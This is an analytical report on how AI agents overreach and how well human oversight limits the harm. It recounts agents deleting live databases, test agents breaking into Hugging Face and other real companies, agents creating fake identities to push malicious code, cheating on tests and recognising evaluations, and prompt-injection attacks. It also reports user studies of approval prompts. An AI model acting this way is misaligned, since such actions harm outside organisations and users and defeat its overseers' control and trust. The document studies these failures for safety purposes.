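Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI tested it before its public release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. These filters are designed to block this kind of activity, so the figures describe the model without an important layer of protection.

According to OpenAI, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published these counts, so they probably come from a different set of runs than the 29.2% figure. Clear instructions take little effort to write, and this reduction is a good reason to write them. But an explicit limit doesn't always hold, as the two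 remaining runs show, and whoever writes the instructions has to think of the limit in advance.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. In some of these cases, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If the harness had made the agent wait for a person to respond, the attack would have stopped unless that person approved it.

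AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests, so a company that had seen only one set of results would have wrongly predicted the other. Sol attacked an off-limits system in more than half of OpenAI's hardest cyber tasks and Astra in none, yet Astra completed over four times as many attacks as Sol in AISI's simulation. One possible reason is that a supply-chain attack takes many steps, so a weaker model may attempt one and fail, although AISI also found that Astra engaged in such activity more often. Another is that the tests tempted the models in different ways. OpenAI says that it did not train Astra on tasks built to resemble its own test, but it did penalise cheating in training, and the effect of that training may carry over to some situations and not others.

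The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates count shortcuts as well as explicitly prohibited actions, and much of this cheating would therefore be less serious than a supply-chain attack.

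### Models that recognise a test

Language models can behave differently if they detect signs of a test, so the results may be a poor guide to how they usually behave. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can search it for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation".

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days to test it.

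In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left those tasks out to try to remove the effect of models suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

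Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in a real environment. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted errors in it. It may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt. If so, the 29.2% figure would overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI could not yet say how much this mattered. But in earlier incidents, before going beyond their limits, models from other companies had stated that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks its environment is simulated is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

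The incidents also show that agents overreach outside simulations. In one series of AISI's tests, agents took 19 actions beyond their scope in 10 of 122 runs, some directed at real people and organisations.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal whose sandbox it was. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. OpenAI's replayed tasks avoid part of this problem because they start from real conversations. To check how realistic they were, OpenAI had a model compare each replay with the original and pick the real one. The model picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

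The LessWrong essay objects more broadly to inferring a model's alignment from its scores on everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic does it. The objection is strong against a claim that a model will respect limits in general, but weaker when a company only wants to know how often an agent discloses customer data while answering questions about invoices, provided that the test resembles the agent's actual work.

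### What would justify relying on the model

Training has clearly made some failures rarer. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against Sol, and Astra produced about half as many serious flags as Sol on OpenAI's replayed tasks. The added benefit of filters is less clear, because OpenAI and AISI switched off many of them to test the models alone, and Nasr and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker can defeat filters that perform very well against fixed attacks.

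The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can do and how often people attack it. Suppose the accounts agent has a payment tool, receives 500 hostile emails a year, and has no other safeguard. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 1% a year, the company needs a model that follows the instructions in fewer than about one in 50,000 hostile emails.

Testers would need roughly 150,000 attempts without a success to establish a rate as low as one in 50,000. If *n* independent attempts all fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,810 attempts all failed, the rate would probably be below 0.17%, but at that rate an attacker who sent 500 emails would more likely than not succeed at least once. These figures also assume that the test attacks are as good as the real ones.

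The model does not need to resist attacks as reliably if a second safeguard backs it up. If that safeguard independently catches nine in ten attacks, the model could fail ten times as often for the same overall risk.

The most convincing evidence would come from outsiders attacking the finished product, including its filters, with time to adapt and many thousands of attempts. Overreach would also have to stay rare in tests the developer had not seen and in records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. AISI's simulation was a test of this kind, but only of the model itself, and Astra did badly.

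Even a good result might not last long, since it applies to one model with one set of tools. By December 2026, AISI was already reporting on a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer model broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, typically in about 15 hours, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43. AISI had instructed both models to carry out the attack and disabled their safeguards, so the test measured ability rather than overreach. But a more capable agent can do more damage each time it overreaches, so the acceptable failure rate falls as ability grows.

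## What agents with the power to act have done

AISI ran its supply-chain test on a fake network, where Astra could not hurt anybody. Other agents have deleted real companies' data and broken into real computers. Some of these agents were products in ordinary use by customers. Others were being evaluated with some safeguards switched off, and reached the internet through a software flaw, a misunderstanding or a deliberate decision by the testers.

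### Deleted databases and files

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login that didn't match.
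2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

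The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

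When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the reply at length. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action whether or not it is true. The command and the key are better evidence, and Railway's account agrees with Crane's on both.

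The deletion was partly a mistake, if the agent did confuse the two databases. It was also overreach, because the agent used a key that nobody had given it for this task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software on request. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he found the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but his posts, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces, show that he tried anyway and the restoration worked. Replit's chief executive called the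 deletion unacceptable, and the company started separating test databases from live ones automatically, according to Fortune (2025).

Reports of deletions continued in the autumn of 2026:

- A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had completed ten repair jobs correctly and then deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The eleventh job was to clear out and rebuild a test copy of his files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) explains that 614 folders in the test copy were really links to the originals. The deletion also damaged the project's version history, which was on the same computer.
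- William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he got them back through Dropbox, an online storage service.
- A Swedish television series lost its entire finished edit weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an agent access to the server shortly beforehand, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup system, and moved the series from November to 2027.

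The Swedish case may not involve an agent's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an agent, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. The developer's case rests on his own account.

The agents in these cases needed only permission to delete, and no unusual skill. The damage depended mostly on whether somebody had a copy that the deletion didn't touch. Baude had one in Dropbox, and Railway had snapshots for disasters such as a data centre fire. That protection had limits. Another Railway customer asked for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after wiping data from inside a database rather than deleting the whole volume. A reply on the support forum said the two situations were very different.

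### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

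OpenAI asked three outside researchers to study what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs could not be broken into through the permitted flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through an internal server meant to supply them with software packages, and eventually used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server.

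Agents found passwords and keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

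OpenAI says the agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. If learning about the scorer was their main motive, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

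According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others. The 700 attackers made up at most a few percent of the agents in the test, but most of the rest never found the message board. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. That training may explain much of the behaviour, but investigating it was outside the researchers' remit.

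Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI's own chronology includes these:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop.
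- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package server. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, shut the server down and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents found new weaknesses and had a new message board by the following evening.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI discovered its role only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about agents attacking its own research systems. By then the attack had been over for a week. Wijk and colleagues say activity had dropped sharply in part because many agents' runs had ended,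 including those of all the main coordinators they could identify.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI or from data that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read unredacted transcripts, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earliest warning signs. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the enormous transcripts, even though agents running on Sol had joined the attack. They found that it made errors and accepted other agents' excuses uncritically. They are less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident.

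### Three companies that Claude took for part of a test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into real organisations in six of them. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a firm that builds hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet connection was live.

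Each of the three organisations encountered a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it broke in, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
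- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. This fairly describes how each case began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it recognised a real company. Mythos 5 falls somewhere in between. It noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

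Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging. But the models faced different situations, and the two newer ones each appear in a single run. Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident of an improvement.

None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic. The two it had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the break-ins, the earliest of which happened in April.

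### The runs in which AISI's agents went too far

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed for a difficult hacking exercise. It also had the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs.

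In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. A maintainer recognised the problem and refused to add the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and some later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it started, when security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It shut down every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. AISI admits that several cases nearly turned out worse, and that people's alertness rather than a technical barrier prevented this.

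The agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't explain all of the behavior, since some agents behaved the same way when they had all the information they needed.

Many of the agents in these cases got stuck on their tasks before they overstepped their authority. The PocketOS agent had a login that didn't match, many of the agents at OpenAI had impossible tasks, and two of Anthropic's three models could not reach their target. It would be useful to know how often stuck agents give up instead, but investigators looking for break-ins have little reason to count those runs.

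### Hijacked agents and agents in the hands of attackers

Cases in which an outsider hijacked an agent and caused serious, confirmed losses are harder to find. The cryptocurrency thefts that Stein mentions are among the few. Attackers can also use the software supply chain. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant, that quietly installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had recently shown that an outsider could hijack the agent that Cline's developers used to sort bug reports and, through it, reach their publishing credentials.

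The direct damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program that users could remove. The same access would have let the attacker distribute much more harmful software. The case shows that one hijacked agent at a software company can affect thousands of people who never gave it access to anything. AISI's agents attempted something related when they planted instructions for other people's coding assistants to find.

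The best-known case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The company banned the accounts and notified the victims it had identified.

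Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as novel as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. It also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if people believe that AI attacks are formidable. But Anthropic also reported details that made Claude look less impressive, including that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work and that the hackers mostly used ordinary tools.

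Misuse is better established in the attack on Monterrey's water utility, because outside specialists examined the evidence. Unlike the test cases, both campaigns used products that anyone could buy, so they show that determined people can sometimes get past those products' safeguards.

### Who noticed, and what could be undone

The table covers the main cases without an attacker and leaves out the disputed Swedish case. "Trigger" means whatever immediately preceded the harmful action.

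| Case | Access | Trigger | First to notice | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Command line and an overly powerful key | Mismatched login | The customer | Yes, within about three days |
| Replit | Live database | Unclear | The user | Yes |
| Developer's files | Files on his computer | Clearing a test copy | The agent | No recovery reported |
| Law professor's notes | His files | Updating page numbers | The agent | Yes |
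| Hugging Face | Package server, then exposed credentials | Impossible tasks | The victim | Access closed, but data already copied |
| Anthropic's three cases | Accidental internet connection | Hacking exercise | Anthropic, up to three months later | Repairs under way by 30 July |
| AISI | Deliberate internet access | Hacking exercise | AISI, after three days | No lasting harm found |

People notice a deletion quickly because something they need is gone. A stolen copy leaves the original in place, so the victim may never find out. Deletion is also easier to reverse than theft, provided there is a backup. Hugging Face could replace its passwords but could not delete somebody else's copy of its data.

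How visible the harm is affects which cases become public. An agent that wipes a database gives the database's owner a reason to complain the same day. If an agent quietly reads another company's records, the people who ran it may be the only ones who know, and only if they check.

### What the cases can prove

PocketOS lost its database while using a commercial agent product, even though it had chosen one of the most capable models available and had written rules against destructive commands. The incident shows that this can happen despite such safeguards, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely it is for other customers.

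The test cases are a poorer guide to what a customer should expect. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both claims are plausible, but each company has an interest in making them. The test cases do show that models will sometimes attack real organisations that nobody told them to attack, when nothing outside the model stops them.

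A company that tests a powerful agent is also using it, and the harm to Hugging Face was the same even though the agents were only being tested. AISI similarly concludes that agents inside a laboratory can harm outsiders before a product reaches the public.

To collect incidents involving agents, the security company Cyera studied 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, 344 of them concerned companies, and 137 of those involved real damage, including 65 deletions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, so the two totals probably use different definitions. Cyera has a commercial interest because it sells a product for controlling agents, but the bigger problem is that its study, like other attempts to collect incidents, depends heavily on what people choose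 to report.

Some cases get almost no attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a short post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo says that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and its disk. Nobody replied, and the user later marked the problem as solved. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that many more incidents are happening quietly in companies. Rose also has a commercial interest in selling security, but posts like this one make his claim believable.

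Public reports can also be exaggerated. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), another customer posted screenshots of what looked like a similar disaster. Railway's automatic reply noted that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the agent had never applied them. A researcher who counted incidents by the titles of forum posts alone would have recorded a deletion that apparently didn't happen.

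Counts also depend on what qualifies as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records the break-ins at three organisations as a single entry, but another count could fairly list three incidents, one per victim, or six, one per run. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Adding those 44 to Cyera's 188 would be a mistake, because the lists measure different things and may overlap.

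People also find more cases when they look for them. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler caution that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures don't show that the behaviour began that summer either.

A rate can be calculated only for the tests, where the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong is known. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of AISI's cases and one of Anthropic's, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. AISI used one very hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic searched every run in which Claude could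 have obtained access. Neither rate would apply to an agent doing routine work such as sorting invoices.

Nobody has published a total number of tasks for commercial products, comparable to those 141,006 runs. If companies' agents carried out 65 million tasks during the period that Cyera studied, 65 deletions would mean one per million tasks, but if they carried out 65 billion, it would be one per billion. The true number of deletions is also higher by an unknown amount, so even a good estimate of the number of tasks would not give a reliable rate.

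Hosting companies could produce better figures on how often agents delete data by mistake. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours before they become permanent, so it could count how many deletion requests come from agents and how often customers cancel them. If it counted people's requests in the same way, it could also show whether agents make this mistake more often than people do.

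## How much human oversight limits the harm

A clerk responsible for the accounts agent's payments can approve each one before it goes out, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review the payments at the end of the day. Companies often combine these methods.

### What each form of oversight needs

The clerk has to understand what the agent is doing, have time to respond, have the authority to intervene, and be able to stop or undo the action. What this means in practice depends on when the clerk steps in:

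| | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What the payment will do, given the agent's earlier steps | That something is going wrong while it happens | What the agent changed, and what it should have changed |
| Time | The agent waits, though requests can pile up | The clerk must react before the harmful step finishes | The clerk must find the error before anyone relies on the result |
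| Authority | To refuse, even if a supplier is waiting | To stop the agent halfway through urgent work | To recall the money or restore a backup |
| Stopping or undoing | The harness holds the payment until the clerk answers | The stop command reaches the software that runs the agent | The bank or the backup can still reverse the action |

If one of these conditions fails, the others may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She understood what was happening and had the authority to stop it, but her instruction was only text in a conversation, which the agent could ignore.

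Sometimes nobody on the user's side can undo an agent's action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case from August in which an assistant booking gym classes for its user bypassed the limit on how early customers could book. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user could have discovered this by checking afterwards, but would probably have needed the gym to restore the customer's place.

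### How often people approve requests and let agents run

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

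An Anthropic study from February, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how users' behaviour changes with experience. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, reports that new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while users with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners.

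People seem to move from approving each action to watching as they learn what the agent does well. The rise in interruptions may partly occur because users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the shift towards automatic approval may just be users changing a setting they never liked.

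Users can realistically watch an agent work on a typical task, since the median stretch of work between a user's messages lasted 45 seconds. Few people will watch attentively through the longest stretches, which at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Companies that build their own agents tend to supervise them more closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68% of 60 survey respondents with deployed agents said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The answers date from July to October 2025 and came largely through the researchers' own networks. The paper warns against treating them as estimates for the whole industry. A limit on steps also does little to prevent harm from a single action, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one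 command.

The interviews in the same study describe what some of these people do. At one company, the agent recommends repairs to live systems and engineers carry them out. At another, the agent writes bug reports and cannot change the live system. Engineers at both companies make any changes to live systems themselves, which is a stronger safeguard than approving changes that the agent then makes.

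### What an approval rate can show

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful. A reviewer who blocks only 3 of the harmful actions approves 99.7% of the total, while one who blocks none approves 100%. Their approval rates are almost identical, even though the first reviewer prevented most of the harm.

An approval rate of 97%, like that of Claude Code's users, is just as hard to interpret:

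| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches three | 3 of 5 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Catches none | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.15 on average | About 30 | 97% |
| Catches all five, but is overcautious | 5 of 5 | 25 | 97% |

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. It may well be right, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports this interpretation. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. But Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also inconclusive, because people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. To measure how well oversight protects against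 harm, researchers have to know which actions were harmful, and the simplest way to do that is to plant harmful actions for users to review.

### Whether people catch a harmful request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

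Anthropic reported this result while arguing that an automated reviewer should take over this job. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over the session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

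Yan found much better protection in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The participants were 113 Americans who did not work in software. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in ordinary language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Both differences from Anthropic's test probably helped, although the harms in the two tests were also quite different.

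Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, and approving it arguably authorises it. A public post saying that the user was travelling, which could alert burglars to an empty house, went through 21% of the time.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group with no rules did. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead, 133 had the participant's approval. They still felt about as much in control as everyone else. It is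 not clear why they were more lenient, but having set the rules may have made the remaining requests seem safer.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Even an attentive clerk can approve a harmful action if the harm comes from an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a case similar to that of the office agent in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. When the agent asks to send the report to the auditor, the recipient, the tool and the file name all look right.

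They tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
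| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Spelling out the consequence seemed to help further, but the estimated effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more, so it may have had no effect. Even with the best prompt, the reviewers approved almost one harmful request in four. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than a clerk would see at work, and reviewers who rarely meet a harmful request would probably do worse.

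Commercial products mostly give people much less to go on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. (Some reports had both problems.)

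### Hijacked agents and plausible work

An approval prompt at least alerts people to a decision they have to make. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a hijacked agent while they are busy with something else. The 303 participants did realistic jobs with an agent's help, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. An attacker had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or did. In the hiring task, for instance, a hidden note in one CV could bias the agent's recommendation.

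Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts were often easier to fool, apparently because they focused on how the agent was working rather than on whether its answer made sense. Security warnings often increased people's trust because they made the agent seem open about its risks. Effective warnings interrupted people and made checking easy.

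Li and colleagues attribute part of this to automation bias. The participants had handed over a task and wanted to know whether it was done, so they were in a different frame of mind from someone reading an unexpected email from a stranger. The clerk who reads the agent's summary of supplier debts is in the same position as the participants.

Reviewing finished work has a similar weakness. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers build small features with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error that failed the automatic checks, and the programmers readily noticed it. In others the code was wrong but passed the checks, and the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such errors, even though the instructions stated that the checks covered just the basics.

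In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer was confident or very confident that the code met the requirements, so confidence is a poor signal of when to look again. Time spent on the task was a better signal. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of that difference must be time spent on the repair.

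Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit Dhanorkar (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, in which developers reported treating passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Passing tests also misled the programmers here.

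Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask the same programmers to check code written by a human colleague, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of finding subtle errors.

There is less evidence about people watching agents as they work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on manipulative websites by themselves and eight while watching an agent operate a browser. Hossain and colleagues summarise research of this kind as showing that watching an agent helps people avoid the manipulation, but also tires them and narrows their attention. Someone following the agent's clicks closely can miss what is elsewhere on the page.

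### How fast harm happens and how fast people notice

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Hossain's volunteers needed a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest prompt, so someone watching that agent could hardly have understood the command and stopped it in time. The agent that wiped a developer's files took 103 seconds, so a person at the keyboard might have interrupted it, but only after it had deleted thousands of files. For actions this fast, people have to decide beforehand or be able to undo the damage.

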